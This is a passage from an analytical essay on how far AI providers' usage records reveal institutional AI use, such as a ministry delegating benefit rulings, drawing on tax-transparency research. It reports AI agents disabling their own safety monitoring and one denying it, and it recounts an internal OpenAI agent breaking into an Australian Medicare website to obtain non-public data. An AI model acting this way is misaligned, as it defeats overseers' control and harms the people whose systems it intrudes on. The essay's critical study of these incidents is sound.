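The biggest difference from wage reporting is that a ministry can host its own AI model, while few employees can become their own employer to avoid a wage report. Offshore banking is a closer match. Since the middle of the last decade, banks in more than 100 countries have automatically reported foreigners' accounts under the Common Reporting Standard. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) describes leaked data from a bank on the Isle of Man. For 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, the duty to report fell on somebody other than the bank, such as a fund or a trust company. Some of these firms were controlled by the clients they had to report,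 so those clients were in effect reporting themselves. A ministry that hosts its own model is in the same position, because it holds the only log of its requests.

### What it costs to leave

A deployer that wants to hide its AI use has to weigh secrecy against a worse or more expensive service. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that the use comes to light if it stays in a provider's records, and *q* the chance if it doesn't. *L* is what exposure would cost the deployer. Leaving pays when

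(p − q) × L > K + H + S

where *K* is the value of the capability lost by switching models, *H* is the cost of hosting and *S* is the cost of staff.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of running a small model at $2,000, the price of one graphics card. OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-OSS needed two data-centre chips, which together cost $30,000, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 needed $240,000 of chips. These are 2025 prices for 2025 models, and the analysis leaves out staff costs.

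Pan and colleagues also estimate that the hardware for GPT-OSS would pay for itself in four to 31 months, depending on which commercial service it replaced. But they assume the server is busy throughout working hours, and their formula counts two tokens of output for every token of input. The disability ministry's requests are nearly all input. At the GPT-5 prices in the paper, its 10,000 files would cost about $400 a year to process, so $30,000 of hardware would take about 75 years to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

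Suppose the ministry buys the server anyway. It spreads the $30,000 over three years, spends $50,000 a year on half a technician's time, and loses $10,000 a year to mistakes that a better model would have avoided. The last figure is small because open-weight models come close to closed ones on this kind of task. Keeping its AI use out of provider records then costs the ministry $70,000 a year, or $7 a claim. If exposure would cost $2 million in reopened cases and lawyers' fees, the server is worth its cost when provider records would add more than 3.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of exposure.

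Anthropic's published totals don't currently identify the ministry, so they give it little reason to leave Anthropic or worry about what its supplier's account contains. Deliberate evasion is fairly unlikely when statistics can't expose anyone, but the same use can still be missing by accident because of contracts and resellers.

### People who know

If a ministry runs the model on its own servers, its officials still know about the AI use. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, use a similar point to explain why employers' wage reports are mostly honest. An employer and a worker could agree to hide part of a salary and share the tax saved. But in a firm with many employees and accurate books, any employee could reveal the arrangement, so it can't last.

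If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the probability that nobody reveals it that year is 95% for five people and 13% for 200. A large staff therefore raises *q* in the inequality above, and a deployer gains less from keeping its AI use out of the provider's records if somebody is likely to talk anyway.

I would not lean on this too heavily in the ministry's case, a lawyer for the applicants might say, and with some reason.

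Workers who take part of their pay in secret know that they are breaking the law, but staff who help the ministry conceal its AI use may not know that they are concealing anything. The technicians may believe that the server exists to protect applicants' medical histories, which it also does. The officials who sign the decisions know how little they read, but they may never have seen the register entry that calls the software "drafting support". Only someone who knows both how little the officials read and what the register says could reveal the concealment.

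### Who leaves first

The inequality also predicts that uses with high *L* and low *K* will disappear from the records first. *L* is highest where exposure would let people reopen decisions or sue, so a benefits office has more reason to hide its AI use than a parks department that drafts newsletters. *K* is lowest for short, rule-bound tasks that a weaker model does well. A request to answer "grant" or "refuse" meets both conditions. Work that needs the best available model for hours at a time will tend to stay in the records, whether or not exposure would embarrass the deployer.

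Larger deployers also have more reason to leave a provider, because *S* barely changes when the caseload doubles, while the number of decisions that somebody could reopen doubles. Banks, armed forces and large agencies often have servers and technicians already, so leaving costs them less than it would cost a small council. An official with a personal chat account has little at stake in published totals and will probably stay, which makes individual misuse easier to see than institutional policy.

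A deployer can also stop using a provider for one task while still using it for others. If the ministry moved its AI work on rulings to its own server but kept using Claude for letters and meeting notes, its account would still look active, and its usage would match the drafting support that the register describes.

### When penalties depend on the records

Suppose 100 offices let a model decide their cases, and the value they put on secrecy is spread evenly between zero and $100,000 a year. If running the model outside a provider's service costs an extra $70,000 a year, 30 offices leave and 70 stay in the records. Suppose a regulator then starts fining offices based on those records, which doubles the value of secrecy to each office. If all 100 still let a model decide their cases, a total of 65 leave and 35 stay. The regulator sees the number of offices using models fall by half, from 70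 to 35, although all 100 still use them.

A fine would also persuade some offices to stop delegating to AI, which is its purpose. But the provider can't tell whether an office has stopped delegating or taken its AI use elsewhere.

Ecuador's tax authority had a related problem when it began using third-party data to check firms' tax returns. In 2011 and 2012 it told almost 8,000 firms that their reported revenue was lower than other sources indicated, and asked them to correct their returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) report in *Dodging the Taxman* that only 10% to 20% did so. Those firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added, so they owed very little more tax. They most often adjusted "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard for an outsider to check.

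The ministry could respond similarly to a provider's log by admitting to every request and adding that officials had treated each answer as advice, a claim the log couldn't disprove.

Firms also corrected more when the authority told them more. Those told the exact discrepancy raised their reported revenue by 93 cents per dollar of it, compared with 36 cents for those told only that a discrepancy existed. Among firms that were told the exact discrepancy and amended their returns, more than a third matched the authority's figure exactly. Carrillo and colleagues infer that firms were misreporting both before and after the letters. A regulator who told the ministry about 6,000 logged rulings would probably get a register entry corrected to 6,000, even if the ministry's own server had handled another 4,000.

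These letters concerned returns firms had already filed, for transactions they could no longer change. AI logs from before a penalty was announced would have the same advantage, since nobody yet had a reason to avoid creating them. But providers often delete the text of prompts and responses within a month, so a regulator who gives a year's notice might find only account names and token counts from before the announcement.

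### Falling use or falling coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant AI use that appears in the records. If the records are accurate as far as they go, then

true involvement = observed use / coverage

Recorded AI use can fall while actual use rises, if the share of use that the records capture falls faster than recorded use does. Suppose a provider's records show AI involvement in 20% of a country's benefit decisions, and capture 80% of the decisions that involve AI. Actual use is then 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. A year later, the records show 15% and capture only 50% of the decisions that involve AI, so actual use is 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%. Recorded use has fallen by a quarter while actual use has risen by a fifth.

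Something similar happened to offshore bank deposits after 2009, when the G20 countries pressed tax havens to sign treaties on exchanging bank information. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) uses data on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' home country. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. French deposits then rose in havens that had no treaty with France, and two years into the crackdown the worldwide total was unchanged. Evasion would have appeared to be falling to anyone who looked only at the accounts covered by treaties.

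The data don't distinguish tax evaders from companies with lawful deposits. Most of the money didn't move, possibly because the treaties barely raised the risk of detection. A government could ask only about a named person it already suspected. The United States made 894 such requests in five years, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

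Automatic reporting raised the risk of being caught much more and left fewer places to move money. In Denmark it may have closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, according to Parrinello, who doubts that every country will do as well. For AI, this suggests that a reporting duty on one or two providers would mostly move customers elsewhere. A duty on all providers and hosting companies at once would probably work better, though it wouldn't cover a ministry that runs a model on its own servers.

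Coverage has to be measured for the use in question, not for AI traffic in general. If a provider handles a million requests, 20,000 of them for rulings, and half of those 20,000 move to private servers, its records still cover 99% of the original requests but only 50% of those for rulings.

### When nobody knows the coverage

Coverage is hard to estimate even for banks, which keep careful accounts and have a legal duty to report. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, Boas, Collin and colleagues compared the wealth that banks reported with separate estimates of offshore wealth. For the countries with the most detailed data, they estimated coverage at between 38% and 93%. With a range that wide, an observed 20% could mean a true figure anywhere from 22% to 53%.

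Dividing observed use by the highest plausible coverage gives the lowest possible value for total use, and dividing it by the lowest plausible coverage gives the highest. The table shows both values for the two years in the example above.

| How well coverage is known (80%, then 50%) | Involvement in year 1, with 20% observed | Involvement in year 2, with 15% observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 25% | 30% |
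| To within 2.5 points | 24% to 26% | 29% to 32% |
| To within 10 points | 22% to 29% | 25% to 38% |
| Not at all | 20% to 100% | 15% to 100% |

With an error of 10 points, the ranges overlap, so involvement could have gone up or down. An error of 2.5 points is small enough to show that it went up.

Random audits on the Danish model could estimate the missing figure, which is the share of AI-assisted decisions that appear in providers' logs. Auditors would pick decisions at random, inspect the deployers' own systems to find which ones involved AI, and look for those in the logs. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 AI-assisted decisions, and to within 2.5 points about 1,500. If AI is involved in 30% of decisions, auditors would have to inspect some 5,000 to find those 1,500.

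By then, however, they would have measured involvement directly and wouldn't need the provider's figure for that year. The provider's records would be useful for following changes between audits if coverage stayed constant, but a new penalty would be likely to change it.

The bottom row of the table is useful because it sets a minimum. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so actual use is at least as high as observed use, provided that false alarms from the classifier aren't inflating the observed figure. If the country's ministries state that AI plays a part in 5% of decisions and the records show 15%, the statement is wrong whatever the coverage. If the records show 2%, they can't confirm the statement, because they may be missing some use.

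### False identities and planted conversations

A deployer whose AI use is recorded may still try to distort the records, for instance by putting the account in the name of a contractor or a shell company. Bank reporting suggests this matters most for the largest customers. In the 16 countries that Parrinello discusses, companies and other entities held only 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. Tax authorities could match a taxpayer to between 82% and 96% of the accounts that individuals held directly, but in Denmark and Britain they could trace only 60% of the reportable shell entities to their true owners.

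An investigator who asks for the ministry's logs will not find them if they are recorded under a misleading name. The name distorts a national total much less, because the requests can still be counted, although they may be assigned to the wrong industry.

Someone could also send a provider conversations just to change its statistics. Anthropic considered this in the threat model for its outside research programme and judged it impractical. Its argument mainly concerns a stranger who wants to expose another user. That person wouldn't know the sampling dates or the researchers' question in advance. The planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous volume, form a cluster large enough to publish, and pass automated and human review. Even then, they would change only a few general labels.

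Much of this reply fails against a large deployer that only wants to change a proportion. Its software can send requests all year, so it doesn't need to know the dates. Random sampling doesn't filter out planted traffic either. If 1% of all conversations are planted, about 2,500 in a random sample of 250,000 will be. Requests from one template are also very likely to cluster together, and a reviewer who sees only the cluster's description can't tell whether anyone meant the conversations seriously.

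Two other protections work better. The outside researchers' samples exclude business customers, and each cluster must include a minimum number of accounts. If Anthropic extended this research to business customers, the account minimum would have to provide most of the protection. It would stop a single deployer from creating a published category, but the deployer's planted requests could still count towards the total and so change the other percentages.

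A single ministry would gain almost nothing by shifting a national figure in this way. It would have more reason to disguise the usage on its own account if a regulator were examining it. By adding harmless requests, the ministry could reduce 10,000 rulings from half of its traffic to a hundredth, though a genuine increase in letter-writing could have the same effect. The number of rulings would still be 10,000, so an investigator should rely on counts rather than shares. Companies that want to seem more advanced than they are have a motive to exaggerate their AI use, and they can climb a ranking by tokens by generating text that nobody reads.

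Usage records also depend on AI systems leaving them intact. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

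## Whether providers can be trusted to report what they see

A provider could hold complete records of the disability ministry's requests and tell nobody about them. It could also mislead by choosing which correct figures to publish. Most complaints about OpenAI's and Anthropic's research concern choices of this kind: which subjects the companies study, which results they stress, and how long they wait before reporting bad news.

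### What providers gain and lose by publishing

Usage figures help a provider sell its products and, increasingly, its shares. In August 2026, Anthropic was planning a $2 trillion stock market listing and OpenAI was working towards its own, according to *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026). Providers also have to think about audiences other than investors.

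| Provider's interest | Bias to expect in its published figures |
|---|---|
| Showing growth | Heavy emphasis on total volume, agents and the fastest-growing uses |
| Protecting customers | Nothing about named organisations, and broad categories where only a few customers do something |
| Avoiding regulation | Few studies of benefit rulings, hiring or policing, and a lot about human oversight |
| Appearing open | Plenty of detail on harmless subjects, with an occasional mildly embarrassing result |

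A provider might count the ministry's 10,000 requests towards its public-sector growth and describe them as help for caseworkers. The count would be right, but an applicant wouldn't learn that the model had answered "grant" or "refuse". Published totals are generally more likely to be too high than too low, but providers are less likely to study the delegation of sensitive decisions.

A provider's interest in growth can influence even modest findings. In *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Axios covered fairly restrained results about AI and jobs but still reminded readers that Anthropic benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary.

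### Departures from OpenAI's economics team

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as data on the jobs it might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two members of the economic research team had quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

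According to WIRED, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal Slack message that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world also has to take responsibility for the outcomes. That is a reasonable view of what a company should do about lost jobs. It doesn't answer the complaint, because outsiders can't judge the company's solutions without seeing its evidence on the problem.

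The team's place in the company somewhat supports Cunningham's description. Its head, the chief economist Ronnie Chatterji, reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and made his name in political damage control. Until 2024 the economists belonged to a policy research group under Miles Brundage. They moved under Chatterji when Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded the group, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage had also found the limits on publishing too tight. He said that so many people at OpenAI reviewed each piece, from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on some important topics. This kind of review can make a company's research one-sided even if nobody decides to suppress a result.

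The evidence is limited because WIRED relied partly on unnamed sources and Gizmodo's account does not identify a particular study that OpenAI blocked. The title of Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* also goes further than the words quoted from Cunningham's message, which were about advocacy. None of these accounts describes anyone altering a usage figure.

A provider can seriously mislead readers by publishing selectively, even if it alters no figures. Suppose it studies ten kinds of public office and measures the share of requests that ask a model to rule on somebody's case. The shares run from 2% to 20% in steps of two points and average 11%. If the provider publishes only the five lowest, readers will see an average of 6%, even though every published figure is correct. Medical researchers partly address this problem by registering studies before the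 results are known. A provider could similarly publish its questions in advance, so that outsiders would notice if an answer never appeared.

### Paid academics and a weak result

OpenAI published its study of ChatGPT Enterprise on August 11, 2026. Two of the five authors, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, are listed on the first page with affiliations to Columbia Business School and the Wharton School, but according to a footnote they worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI. Forlini argues that academic names normally suggest the involvement of an impartial outside institution, which was missing here, and asks whether the researchers found more than they published.

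Who has access to the data matters more than the payment. Economists take paid work fairly often, and others can usually catch a slanted analysis by rerunning it. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun this one without the company's permission, and an academic who hopes to get access again has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if unpaid.

Forlini's other criticism concerns a small table, on page 35 of the 69-page study, that shows no clear link between revenue per employee and use of ChatGPT. Fortune later corrected the article to say that the revenue figures dated from before the employees started using ChatGPT. The table therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raised revenue, and its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link in either direction.

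Forlini also found a chart showing that total enterprise usage stayed almost flat from October to December 2025. OpenAI published both results, although neither helps it sell subscriptions. A company determined to conceal weak numbers would have left them out. OpenAI did slant its promotion of the study, which emphasized heavy users pulling ahead. A journalist found the less flattering results within two days, which is a good argument for publishing full tables along with the headline figures.

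### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been asked to research medical spending. It first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

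| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI therefore knew by August 12 at the latest. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) gives the same sequence, with discovery in August and notice in September. OpenAI had a record of the breach for 54 days, apparently without noticing it, and then knew about it for at least 29 more days before telling Australia. If the security team found the breach some time before writing it up, OpenAI waited even longer to tell Australia.

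Providers may fail to detect a breach for different reasons than they fail to report it. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), begins the account of how the company became aware with an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. Better searches could shorten the delay in detection, but the delay in reporting depends on people at the company deciding whom to tell, how quickly and in what words.

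OpenAI emailed its notice to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, offered a briefing, and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that Kwon appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, when OpenAI conceded that it had handled the matter badly. The public got the detailed timeline only in late November, after a senator requested the government's documents.

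In OpenAI's favour, it searched an enormous number of old records and reported something Australia had not noticed. This also shows that a provider can search its past logs for a particular kind of event if it has kept them.

The disability ministry's applicants would have less reason to expect a warning. A break-in has an obvious victim, whom security teams customarily warn. When a paying customer's software uses a model to decide benefit claims, nothing has gone wrong from the provider's point of view, so nobody has a reason to search for such use. If an employee did come across it, the contract would protect the customer, and there would be no customary way to tell the applicants.

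### When the provider is also the deployer

The agent in the Medicare case was OpenAI's own, so OpenAI held a record that could embarrass it. AI companies are in the same position whenever they describe their internal use of AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company, which staff direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. According to a Chinese summary on the news site Wallstreetcn, the ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, so the full figure would be higher.

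The researchers had better evidence than any outside survey could collect. The Chinese summary lists usage logs, employment records, output measures, calendars, internal messages, hiring scorecards, staff surveys and 17 long interviews. Anthropic's staff also do little unrecorded work. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the study describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace".

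Agent hours are hard to interpret, however. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours include waiting in the same proportion, they contain only about 1.2 hours of work. If they exclude it, the agents worked six times as long as the staff. Either way, hours don't measure the importance of the work, since an agent may test code all night without settling anything that matters.

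The study also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, which is more relevant to who is in control. Presumably most of them don't read it all, and Wilmers and colleagues describe staff building tools to monitor the agents instead. A benefits official with forty files to clear has the same problem but doesn't have these tools.

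Some figures changed as journalists passed them on. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees devoted 22% of their interactive Claude *sessions* to managing agents, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports 22% of their *time*. Quiroz-Gutierrez also says that agent hours first overtook human hours in March, while Bot Mutiny says May. Wallstreetcn also gives March and says that this count combined autonomous and interactive agents, so the May date may refer to interactive agents alone.

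Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, since Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November. The company didn't respond to the newspaper. The fall in junior staff from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% could suit the company, even though it worries the public and looks like an admission against Anthropic's interest. Prospective shareholders may be pleased to read that a company can triple in size with fewer beginners, and prospective customers may see the result as an advertisement for agents.

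For an outsider, the six-to-one ratio is much the same kind of evidence as the ministry's entry in the AI register. Each comes from the organisation it describes and rests on records that only that organisation can check. The ministry has reasons to understate its use of AI, while Anthropic has reasons to overstate its own.

### Letting outsiders choose the questions

Anthropic's pilot in spring 2026 addressed the problem of providers studying only what suits them. Three outside groups each designed a study of Claude conversations: the SALT Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, the non-profit where Cunningham now works. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

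The outside researchers had limited control. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the software could handle. Lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran the queries on its own servers, at its own expense, and gave the researchers only the resulting totals and descriptions. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse these and share a first draft.

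Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It used the accuracy ground to request corrections to passages about how its software works. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for Anthropic.

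Before handing over the results, staff altered or removed some of the clusters.

| Research group | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford row omits the question whose answers Anthropic withheld entirely. Anthropic says that the cuts on safety grounds covered only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and that it gave the researchers a reason for each change. It has also published the exact outputs they received.

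Cuts too small to affect SALT's main findings could still hide a rare use completely. If requests to rule on other people's cases made up 0.5% of conversations, all of them could be in the 4.28% that Anthropic altered or removed from Stanford's data. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers have only Anthropic's description of the missing material.

The pilot can expose a provider that avoids awkward subjects, because an outside group can ask about them. It is much less able to expose errors in the data. The researchers couldn't confirm that the sample was random or read conversations to check Claude's labels. If Claude tends to describe users as in charge, every group's results will reflect that tendency. And because the pilot excluded business customers, the researchers could not have found the ministry's case software, whatever they asked.

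Another weakness is that Anthropic invited groups it already knew and trusted. This made sense for a first attempt, but a group that wants a second round of data may hesitate to embarrass the company. Anthropic also found the work slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's pilot, starting with who picks the researchers, who runs the queries and what OpenAI may remove.

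An auditor could check the labels without reading anybody's chats. She would open several hundred ordinary accounts and use them to send 5,000 invented benefit files, each with a request for a ruling. She would then give the provider the list of accounts and ask how its software had labelled those requests. If the software had marked 4,500 of them as rulings, its detection rate would be 90%. She could also send invented files with harmless requests to check for false alarms, although she would need many more of those to measure a low error rate. Invented files may be easier to classify than real ones, so the test would probably overstate the software's accuracy slightly. The provider couldn't prepare for the test because it wouldn't know which accounts were hers.

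### What the law requires

None of these arrangements requires a provider to publish anything. US federal law has no general rule requiring AI companies to count or report what customers use their models for. Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the voluntary accord AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Auditors could in principle look at usage logs, but those hired to check safety controls would have little reason to count benefit rulings.

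California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, comes closer to addressing providers' own AI use. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law is about disasters, which it sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach was far below that threshold. The law's whistleblower protections cover catastrophic dangers and violations of the law itself, so they wouldn't protect an economist whose employer had shelved a paper on job losses.

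Under the European Union's AI Act, officials deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" can consider how many registered users it has. They presume that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents. A count of business users would show how widely a model had spread, but not whether those businesses used it to write newsletters or to reject claims.

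The Act sets stricter rules for particular uses. Software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits counts as high-risk, and a ministry in an EU country would have to register its use of such a system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Most of these duties would fall on the ministry and the firm that made its case software. The company behind the underlying language model would not have to report the rulings.

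If these rules applied to the ministry's software, they could reveal far more about the ministry than any published usage statistics. But the Act exempts systems that only perform a preparatory task for an assessment, and the supplier might argue that writing a recommendation for an official to sign is such a task. The argument may well fail, because the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and judging someone's health and income from a file could count as profiling. National authorities can examine software that a supplier has wrongly classed as low-risk, but they would first need some reason to doubt that it only provides "drafting support".
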